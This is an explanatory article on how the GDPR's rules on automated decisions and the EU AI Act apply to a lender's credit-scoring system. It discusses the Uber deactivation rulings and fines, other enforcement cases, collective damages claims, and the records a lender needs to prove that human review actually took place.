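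The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the lender starts using its model in 2026 and doesn't change it, an applicant may have no rights under the Act's high-risk rules for years. A lender that regularly retrains its model shouldn't rely on the exemption, since one of the changes may be large enough to end it. The GDPR has no similar exemption for older systems.

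Some parts of the Act already affect the lender. Article 4 requires it to support its staff's understanding of AI, though since the Omnibus it need not guarantee any particular level. The new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The lender could use sensitive data to check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority. It would have to restrict access to the data, share them with nobody, delete them after correcting the bias, and record why it needed them.

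### Why a human decision-maker changes little under the AI Act

If a lender's officers really decide on refusals, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to those refusals. Their involvement makes much less difference under the AI Act, whose high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose. A system for assessing creditworthiness is on the high-risk list even if an officer makes every decision.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare a person's assessment. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret this narrowly, according to a legal update on Mondaq. A system could count as preparatory if it points an officer to relevant data, but not if it gives her a specific recommendation or evaluation. The exemption also doesn't apply to listed systems that profile people, so it doesn't cover a lender's scoring model.

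Complying with one law doesn't satisfy the other. Under the amended Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from the rule on bias data and one on regulatory test environments. The lender would still break Article 22 of the GDPR if it bought a certified system with an excellent override button and trained its staff, but let the system refuse people without review or a valid exception. Even if its officers reviewed every refusal with care, from December 2027 the lender would break the AI Act if it ignored the provider's instructions or deleted the logs after a month.

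The GDPR and the AI Act overlap more in paperwork than in duties. Since the Omnibus, a deployer may copy parts of its data protection impact assessment into the fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them. The lender's three rows would fit there, since Article 27 covers specific risks to people and the human oversight meant to address them. The lender would also have to cover rights that aren't the GDPR's main focus, such as housing or the rights of children in a family refused a loan, and say how people can complain.

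### The missing joint guidelines

The EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, but they are late. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) expected them early in the new year (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In January the EDPB and EDPS promised them for "later this year". In March Bertuzzi reported that a draft would come out for comment within months (*EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, 2026).

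By June an EDPB official could describe the guidelines' contents, which Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, summarises as transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. The guidelines might allow a single document to serve as both impact assessments. Roccia thought the final version could follow by the end of the year. The two bodies do not appear to have published a draft by early December, and Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, mentions none in her 3 December survey of the month's developments. The lender can still combine the assessments because the Omnibus permits cross-references, but it should keep the parts separable so that each authority can find the part it supervises.

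### When the provider holds the information

If the lender buys its scoring system instead of training one, it still needs to know how the model scores people who have lived abroad before it can fill in the first row of its assessment. The vendor may never have checked this. From December 2027, Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers to supply instructions covering a high-risk system's accuracy, its limits and the oversight it needs, and deployers must use those instructions in their impact assessments. The lender needs the answers now, and a vendor whose older system stays unchanged may never have to provide them under the Act.

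The GDPR requires only some vendors to help the lender with the assessment. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers for the lender is a processor and must help, but one that sells software for the lender's own computers never handles the data, so it is not a processor and has no such duty. The lender also can't excuse a gap by citing the vendor's trade secrets, because the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is of little use to a controller that doesn't hold the secrets itself.

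The contract is therefore the lender's best chance, and it has most bargaining power before it signs. It should ask for:

- error rates for separate groups of applicants, since a single rate of 5% would hide the 50% in the first row
- a description of the training data, including whether they cover people with foreign credit histories
- the factors behind each score, in a form the lender may pass on to applicants
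- a way to hide the score at first, and logs that the lender can export
- permission to test the system with invented applicants

Certificates help with few of these questions. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard under the AI Act covers a provider's quality management. A vendor that follows it is presumed to meet Article 17, but a lender can't learn from this how often the model is wrong about returning nurses. A vendor's own impact assessment is more useful, though the Working Party made clear that the controller must still do one for its particular use.

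If the vendor refuses to answer, the lender can test the system from outside. It could submit 200 old applications from people who later repaid their loans, half of them with credit histories abroad, and compare the two groups' scores. A large difference would reveal the problem, but without one the lender would still know less than the vendor could have told it. The test also leaves out applicants rejected under earlier lending rules.

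A lender that adapts a general chatbot to assess loan applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then normally hand over documentation and disclose known failure modes. The Omnibus keeps an exception for original providers that have clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the lender may have to meet its duties without that information. The lender should check the terms of use for such a clause before it starts adapting the chatbot.

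Finally, the contract needs to cover updates. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the error rates in the lender's assessment are for a model it no longer uses. Four weeks' notice would give the officers time to repeat the planted-error test with the new version.

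## How authorities and courts check compliance

According to the lender's file on its safeguards, officers spend twelve minutes on each refusal and can grant the loan instead, and applicants know what the model does. Nobody outside the company has yet checked whether this matches what happens in practice. Such a check can follow when an applicant sues, when someone complains to the supervisory authority, or when the authority selects lenders to inspect. Article 5 requires the controller to prove that it complies, so the outcome often depends on its records. The most detailed example so far is Uber's dispute with its drivers, first in the Dutch courts and then before the Dutch authority.

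### Two reviewers in Kraków

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber closed the accounts of four drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. It messaged the drivers that the decisions were final, but only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done. The drivers argued in court in Amsterdam that software had in effect dismissed them.

Uber replied that people had made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software used dozens of rules to search for fraud, and two members of the company's operational risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's signal. On paper, this procedure was about as good as the lender's.

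The district court accepted Uber's account in March 2021. Under Dutch civil procedure, a judge treats a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the risk team.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found no proof that the employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures of the risk team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The team worked in Kraków, and the court saw no evidence that it had contacted any of the three.

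The fourth driver lost. Uber stated that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. The interview explains the different outcome, since Uber described the same software and protocols for all four drivers.

An Uber spokesperson said the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. This is fair, because the court judged the evidence in four cases, not the risk team's work in general. A company with the same procedure and better records might have won.

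The lender can't interview 3,000 people a month, but its officers write a short note on each case. A note such as "called applicant on 3 December, received foreign bank statements, income confirmed, refused because of two other loans" would meet the court's objections for that applicant, but a note with only "Reviewed, agree" would not.

### Pay, ride allocation and fraud scores

The Court of Appeal decided two more cases on the same day. In one, six Uber drivers wanted to know how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. In the other, three Ola drivers asked about the company's "fraud probability score" and the earnings profiles it used when allocating rides.

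The court looked at Uber's pricing system as a whole because a single fare hardly affects anyone's life. Uber applied the system to every passenger a driver carried, so its decisions together determined what the driver could earn. After this ruling, a company that automates thousands of small decisions about the same person will find it hard to defend each one as trivial.

Metikoš explains that the court also required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each at an aggregated level, fully enough for drivers to understand the reasons. Both companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade their fraud checks. The court found a complete refusal disproportionate, because the companies could give partial information and still protect their secrets. The CJEU took a similar approach two years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

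The Amsterdam court limited this right to Article 22 decisions. The Austrian authority had applied it more broadly in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš finds the Amsterdam court's reading understandable but unconvincing, and prefers the Austrian one because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. A company that operates in both countries can avoid this conflict by explaining its scores whether or not the decision is fully automated.

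Uber did not comply in time, so in October 2023 the court awarded two of the drivers €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The fine of €824,990,000

In 2020 the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority, the AP, led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The CNIL helped with the checks, the analysis of the evidence and the draft decision (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

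The complaint had already led to two fines: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. The AP announced the third on 21 August 2026. It concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's systems monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. When the systems detected possible fraud, for example because a driver seemed to take detours to inflate fares, they temporarily blocked the account. They also blocked drivers temporarily for low ratings and permanently for persistently low ones.

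The AP found that no human intervened in these decisions. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked, so the AP considered the effects significant and found that Uber had breached Article 22. It also found a breach of Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since ended both violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

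Breaches of these articles can lead to GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts Uber's turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion. The maximum was therefore about €1.78 billion, and the AP's fine was 46% of that, or 1.85% of turnover. The AP's summary does not divide the amount between the two infringements.

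Authorities base the maximum fine on the company's turnover in the year before the decision, not in the years when it broke the rules. Uber's revenue in 2025 was more than four times that of 2020, a pandemic year, so the long procedure considerably raised the maximum fine.

### Uber's reply

Uber disputes both the findings and the amount. As Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters, the company says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The two sides, and the court in 2023, were partly talking about different decisions:

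| Kind of deactivation | Finding against Uber | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | The AP found that a computer decided alone | Such suspensions were usually brief |
| Temporary, for low ratings | The AP found that a computer decided alone | Its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions |
| Permanent, for low ratings | The AP found that a computer sometimes decided alone | It never automated these decisions, and they affected 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 |
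| Permanent, for fraud | The Court of Appeal found the review of three drivers' cases symbolic | People reviewed every case |

Uber cites the 126 drivers as one reason the fine is disproportionate, since it would come to about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers one year and one kind of deactivation, and leaves out everyone whom Uber's systems blocked for a few hours or days. The AP has not published a total.

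Records can settle the dispute over permanent deactivations. If Uber can show who decided each of the 126 drivers' cases, when, and on what information, the AP's finding on this point should be overturned. If it can show only a policy that requires human review, it will be in the same position as in 2023.

Another legal question is whether Article 22 covers the temporary blocks. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court considered that such a block fell outside Article 22 because it had no lasting effect. The AP itself advised the Dutch government in 2024 that an ordinary delay is not significant. But a taxpayer who waits longer for an assessment still has her salary, whereas a blocked driver loses income from the first hour. The AP has the better argument for blocks that last days, but its argument is weaker for a block of twenty minutes, so the judges will probably want to know how long the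 blocks lasted.

Uber has appealed. The EDPB reported on 8 October that no court had made a final decision, and none appears to have ruled by early December. Uber is also contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024.

Human review on request is a safeguard for automated decisions that already fall under an exception, so Mills & Reeve are too lenient in concluding that a person must remain available to step in when someone feels that automation has produced an unfair result. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at Uber's decisions first. PPC Land suggests that the analysis would have been different under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal. Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers made automation necessary, but it would still have had to offer human intervention and inform the drivers.

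### Credit cards in Hamburg and riders in Italy

Most other cases are far smaller. In 2025 the Hamburg data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 over automated refusals of credit card applications. Some of the rejected customers had good credit ratings, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when they asked why. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company later cooperated.

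The breach in Hamburg was in the answers customers received, so a company can be fined for an inadequate explanation even if its automated decisions fall under a valid exception. An inspector examining the lender would want to see the requests for an explanation, the replies and the data behind them, and could check whether the factors given in a letter were the ones that determined the score.

The Italian authority has dealt mostly with food delivery companies. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €2.6 million and Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary €2.5 million. Foodinho scored its riders, and the scores influenced which working hours they could book. The authority found that riders did not know enough about the system, that the company did not ensure accurate and fair results, and that riders had no proper way to reach a person and contest a decision.

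In 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho another €5 million. The investigation followed the death of a young rider in a road accident during a delivery. After he died, the company's system sent his account a standard message saying it had been deactivated for breaking the terms. The authority ordered Foodinho to rewrite such messages. It also found that the app had passed riders' locations to other companies, even when the riders weren't working. An inspection that starts with one automated message can extend to the rest of the software, so controllers should know what messages and data their apps send.

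Authorities and courts often issue orders without a fine. PPC Land lists three recent examples: the Austrian authority declared certain automated credit scores unlawful in September 2025, a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual scores, and a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. For a company whose business depends on a score, such an order can cost more than the Hamburg fine.

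### Checks before anyone complains

In 2026 the Spanish AEPD intervened before a company had started using an AI tool that would analyse CVs, then score and rank the applicants. The company's corporate group was still evaluating the tool. According to Mondaq, the company assured the AEPD that a person would always make the final decision, that the tool did not analyse sensitive characteristics, and that it was subject to periodic audits.

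The AEPD still issued a warning, a preventive measure that does not require the authority to be certain that the company would break the law. It told the company to assess the risks, explain the tool's role to applicants, and ensure that the decision-maker could reach an independent conclusion that the score had not already determined.

In guidance of 7 October 2026, the AEPD explained why the company's assurances were not enough:

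- "A person decides" is insufficient if the reviewers cannot assess the score critically and depart from it.
- "The tool ignores sensitive characteristics" is insufficient without a check for variables that stand in for them. A gap in a CV, for example, may reveal a pregnancy.
- "We review it periodically" is insufficient unless the company can produce documented audits that others can verify.
- A Spanish company remains responsible for its use of a tool that its group developed centrally.

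The company also can't dismiss the warning by arguing that the AEPD knew too little about the tool. The AEPD considers the company responsible for filling in the gaps and adapting the warning to its situation.

The EDPB plans to devote its yearly coordinated action in 2027 to automated decisions in recruitment. It will work like the 2026 transparency checks, and national authorities take part voluntarily. In the 2024 action, on the right of access, 30 authorities contacted 1,185 controllers. The EDPB usually publishes the list of participants when an action starts, in late February or March.

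Employers can use the AEPD's questions to prepare for an inspection. An inspector can check the access logs to see whether recruiters ever opened a CV from the lower part of the ranking, and so doesn't have to ask them whether they feel independent.

Authorities also examine whole industries. In the Netherlands, the AP looked at 29 debt collection agencies that use algorithms to estimate whether people can pay, partly using information from public registers and social media. It found that some decisions were fully automated, according to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026). The AP told the industry to involve a person in decisions with serious consequences, map the data it uses and explain its algorithms to debtors. It planned to discuss the results with the agencies in early December.

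### Why there are so few fines

The GDPR has applied since 2018, but there are still so few Article 22 cases that a single article can list the important ones. Good compliance is unlikely to be the reason. ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) sees a real chance that debt collection agencies take prohibited decisions without knowing it. But the sample was small, and the industry association could not say whether it was representative of its members.

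People rarely complain about something they can't see. In a 2026 AP survey cited by PPC Land, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to have a person step in when a computer decides about them. Even those who know seldom learn whether anybody looked at their case. The customers in Hamburg had reason to be suspicious because their credit was good. When one of the lender's 150 mistaken refusals a month looks plausible to the applicant, the applicant will hardly ever complain.

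Complaints are also hard to prove because the company can say that an employee checked the result, and only its own logs will show whether this is true. The Uber drivers lost on this point in 2021. The accountability rule in Article 5 should help complainants, but only when an authority or a judge demands proof from the company.

The law was also less clear before the SCHUFA judgment in December 2023. A credit agency could argue that it only supplied a number and made no decision, so an authority that fined it risked a long lawsuit with an uncertain result.

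Enforcement is also slow and laborious. The French drivers waited six years for a decision on their blocked accounts. Dutch authorities imposed a fine in only 0.03% of their cases between 2018 and 2023, according to EDPB figures that PPC Land quotes, and a warning or an order takes less work to defend than a fine. An analysis of May 2026 found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. The annulled fines include Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI.

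The Uber fine may change how companies calculate the risk, since it equals about 72% of all GDPR fines in the European Economic Area in 2025. But few companies resemble Uber, and a medium-sized lender is more likely to face a complaint from a determined customer than a fine in the hundreds of millions.

### Organisations that help people complain

Each of the large cases against Uber began with drivers supported by an organisation. Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019. According to Swissinfo's *Uber-Fahrer*, he asked Uber for all the data it held on him and received refusals or incomplete answers. After he helped organise protests, Uber blocked him without giving a reason. He went to the French authority and then met Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.io, a Geneva association that helps people obtain their data.

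Dehaye and the drivers pressed Uber for months and used the files they received to work out how its system operated. The files showed how long drivers had waited, where they had been before accepting a ride and how many rides they had turned down. The right of access thus provided the evidence for a complaint about a different issue. The same can happen to other controllers, because a few dozen applicants who compare their answers can find patterns that none of them would see alone.

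Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. Worker Info Exchange and a drivers' union did much of this work in the Dutch court cases. This also helps authorities, because an organisation can submit 171 similar cases in one file.

Anyone who suffers damage from a breach can also claim compensation under Article 82. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that the person must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not reach any minimum seriousness. For example, suppose an unlawful automatic refusal kept the nurse from a loan at 7% interest, so she borrowed €10,000 elsewhere at 12%. She could claim about €500 for each year if she can show that a lawful process would have led to the loan.

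Claims of this size are rarely worth a lawsuit for one person, so foundations combine them. Stichting WIE International is suing Uber on behalf of everyone who has driven for it since December 2020 in seven countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, according to a summary of its summons in the Dutch court register (*Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*). The claim concerns automated pay and ride allocation, which the AP's fine does not cover. The foundation also alleges that Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' data without a legal ground. It wants Uber to stop, destroy the data and pay damages.

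The economic consultancy Oxera made a preliminary estimate of drivers' losses for the foundation. In its Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% earned less, losing an average of £5,337. These are a claimant's figures, based on rides by drivers whose data the foundation obtained through access requests. Those drivers may differ from the rest. The foundation must also show that the automated decisions caused the fall in income, rather than, for example, a growing number of drivers. PersonalData.io is preparing another collective claim for drivers whose accounts Uber blocked.

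If the claims succeed, damages could become a greater risk than fines, because every person affected adds to the total. A lender that wrongly refused 1,800 people in a year and owed each of them €500 would owe €900,000.

### The evidence to keep

An inspector won't be satisfied with cases the company selects. Suppose she asks for the complete records of 30 of the lender's refusals, chosen at random. If 10% of all refusals have no trace of a real review, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.9³⁰). Officers should write their notes when they make the decision, because a note added after the inspector's letter arrives is worse than no note.

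The lender must also decide how long to keep its records. Uber was fined in 2026 over incidents that began in 2018, so logs kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been useless in that case. But the storage limitation principle forbids the lender to keep everything forever. The lender could reasonably keep individual records, accessible to only a few employees, until applicants can no longer sue under national law, and then keep only test results and statistics without names.

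The lender should be able to produce the following within a few days:

| Evidence | What the lender can prove with it |
|---|---|
| A register of all systems that score, rank or decide about people, including those from its group or a vendor | It has checked for each one whether Article 22 applies, and which legal ground and exception it relies on |
| Consent records, with the wording applicants saw | Applicants who got an instant refusal had agreed to it and had a real alternative |
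| A log of each case: the score, the model version, the reviewer, the documents opened and the time taken | A person considered this refusal before the letter went out |
| The reviewer's note, with any calls or messages to the applicant | The officer looked beyond the score |
| Reviewers' job descriptions, training records and daily workloads | They had the authority, knowledge and time to disagree |
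| Results of planted-error tests and samples, with what changed afterwards | The review catches errors, and the lender acts when it doesn't |
| Documented audits of the model, including results by group and checks for stand-in variables | Its statements about accuracy and discrimination rest on tests |
| Every version of the notice, with its dates and the place where applicants saw it | This applicant received the right information in time |
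| Requests for explanations and reviews, with the replies and their dates | Applicants got true reasons and a person who could change the result |
| All versions of the impact assessment, with the data protection officer's advice and the reasons for each approval | It weighed the risks before launch and again after changes |
| Contracts, test reports and update notices from vendors | It knew what it was buying and which version was running |
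| A record of faults, pauses and corrections, including letters to people affected by the same fault | It can stop the system, and it repairs past cases as well as future ones |
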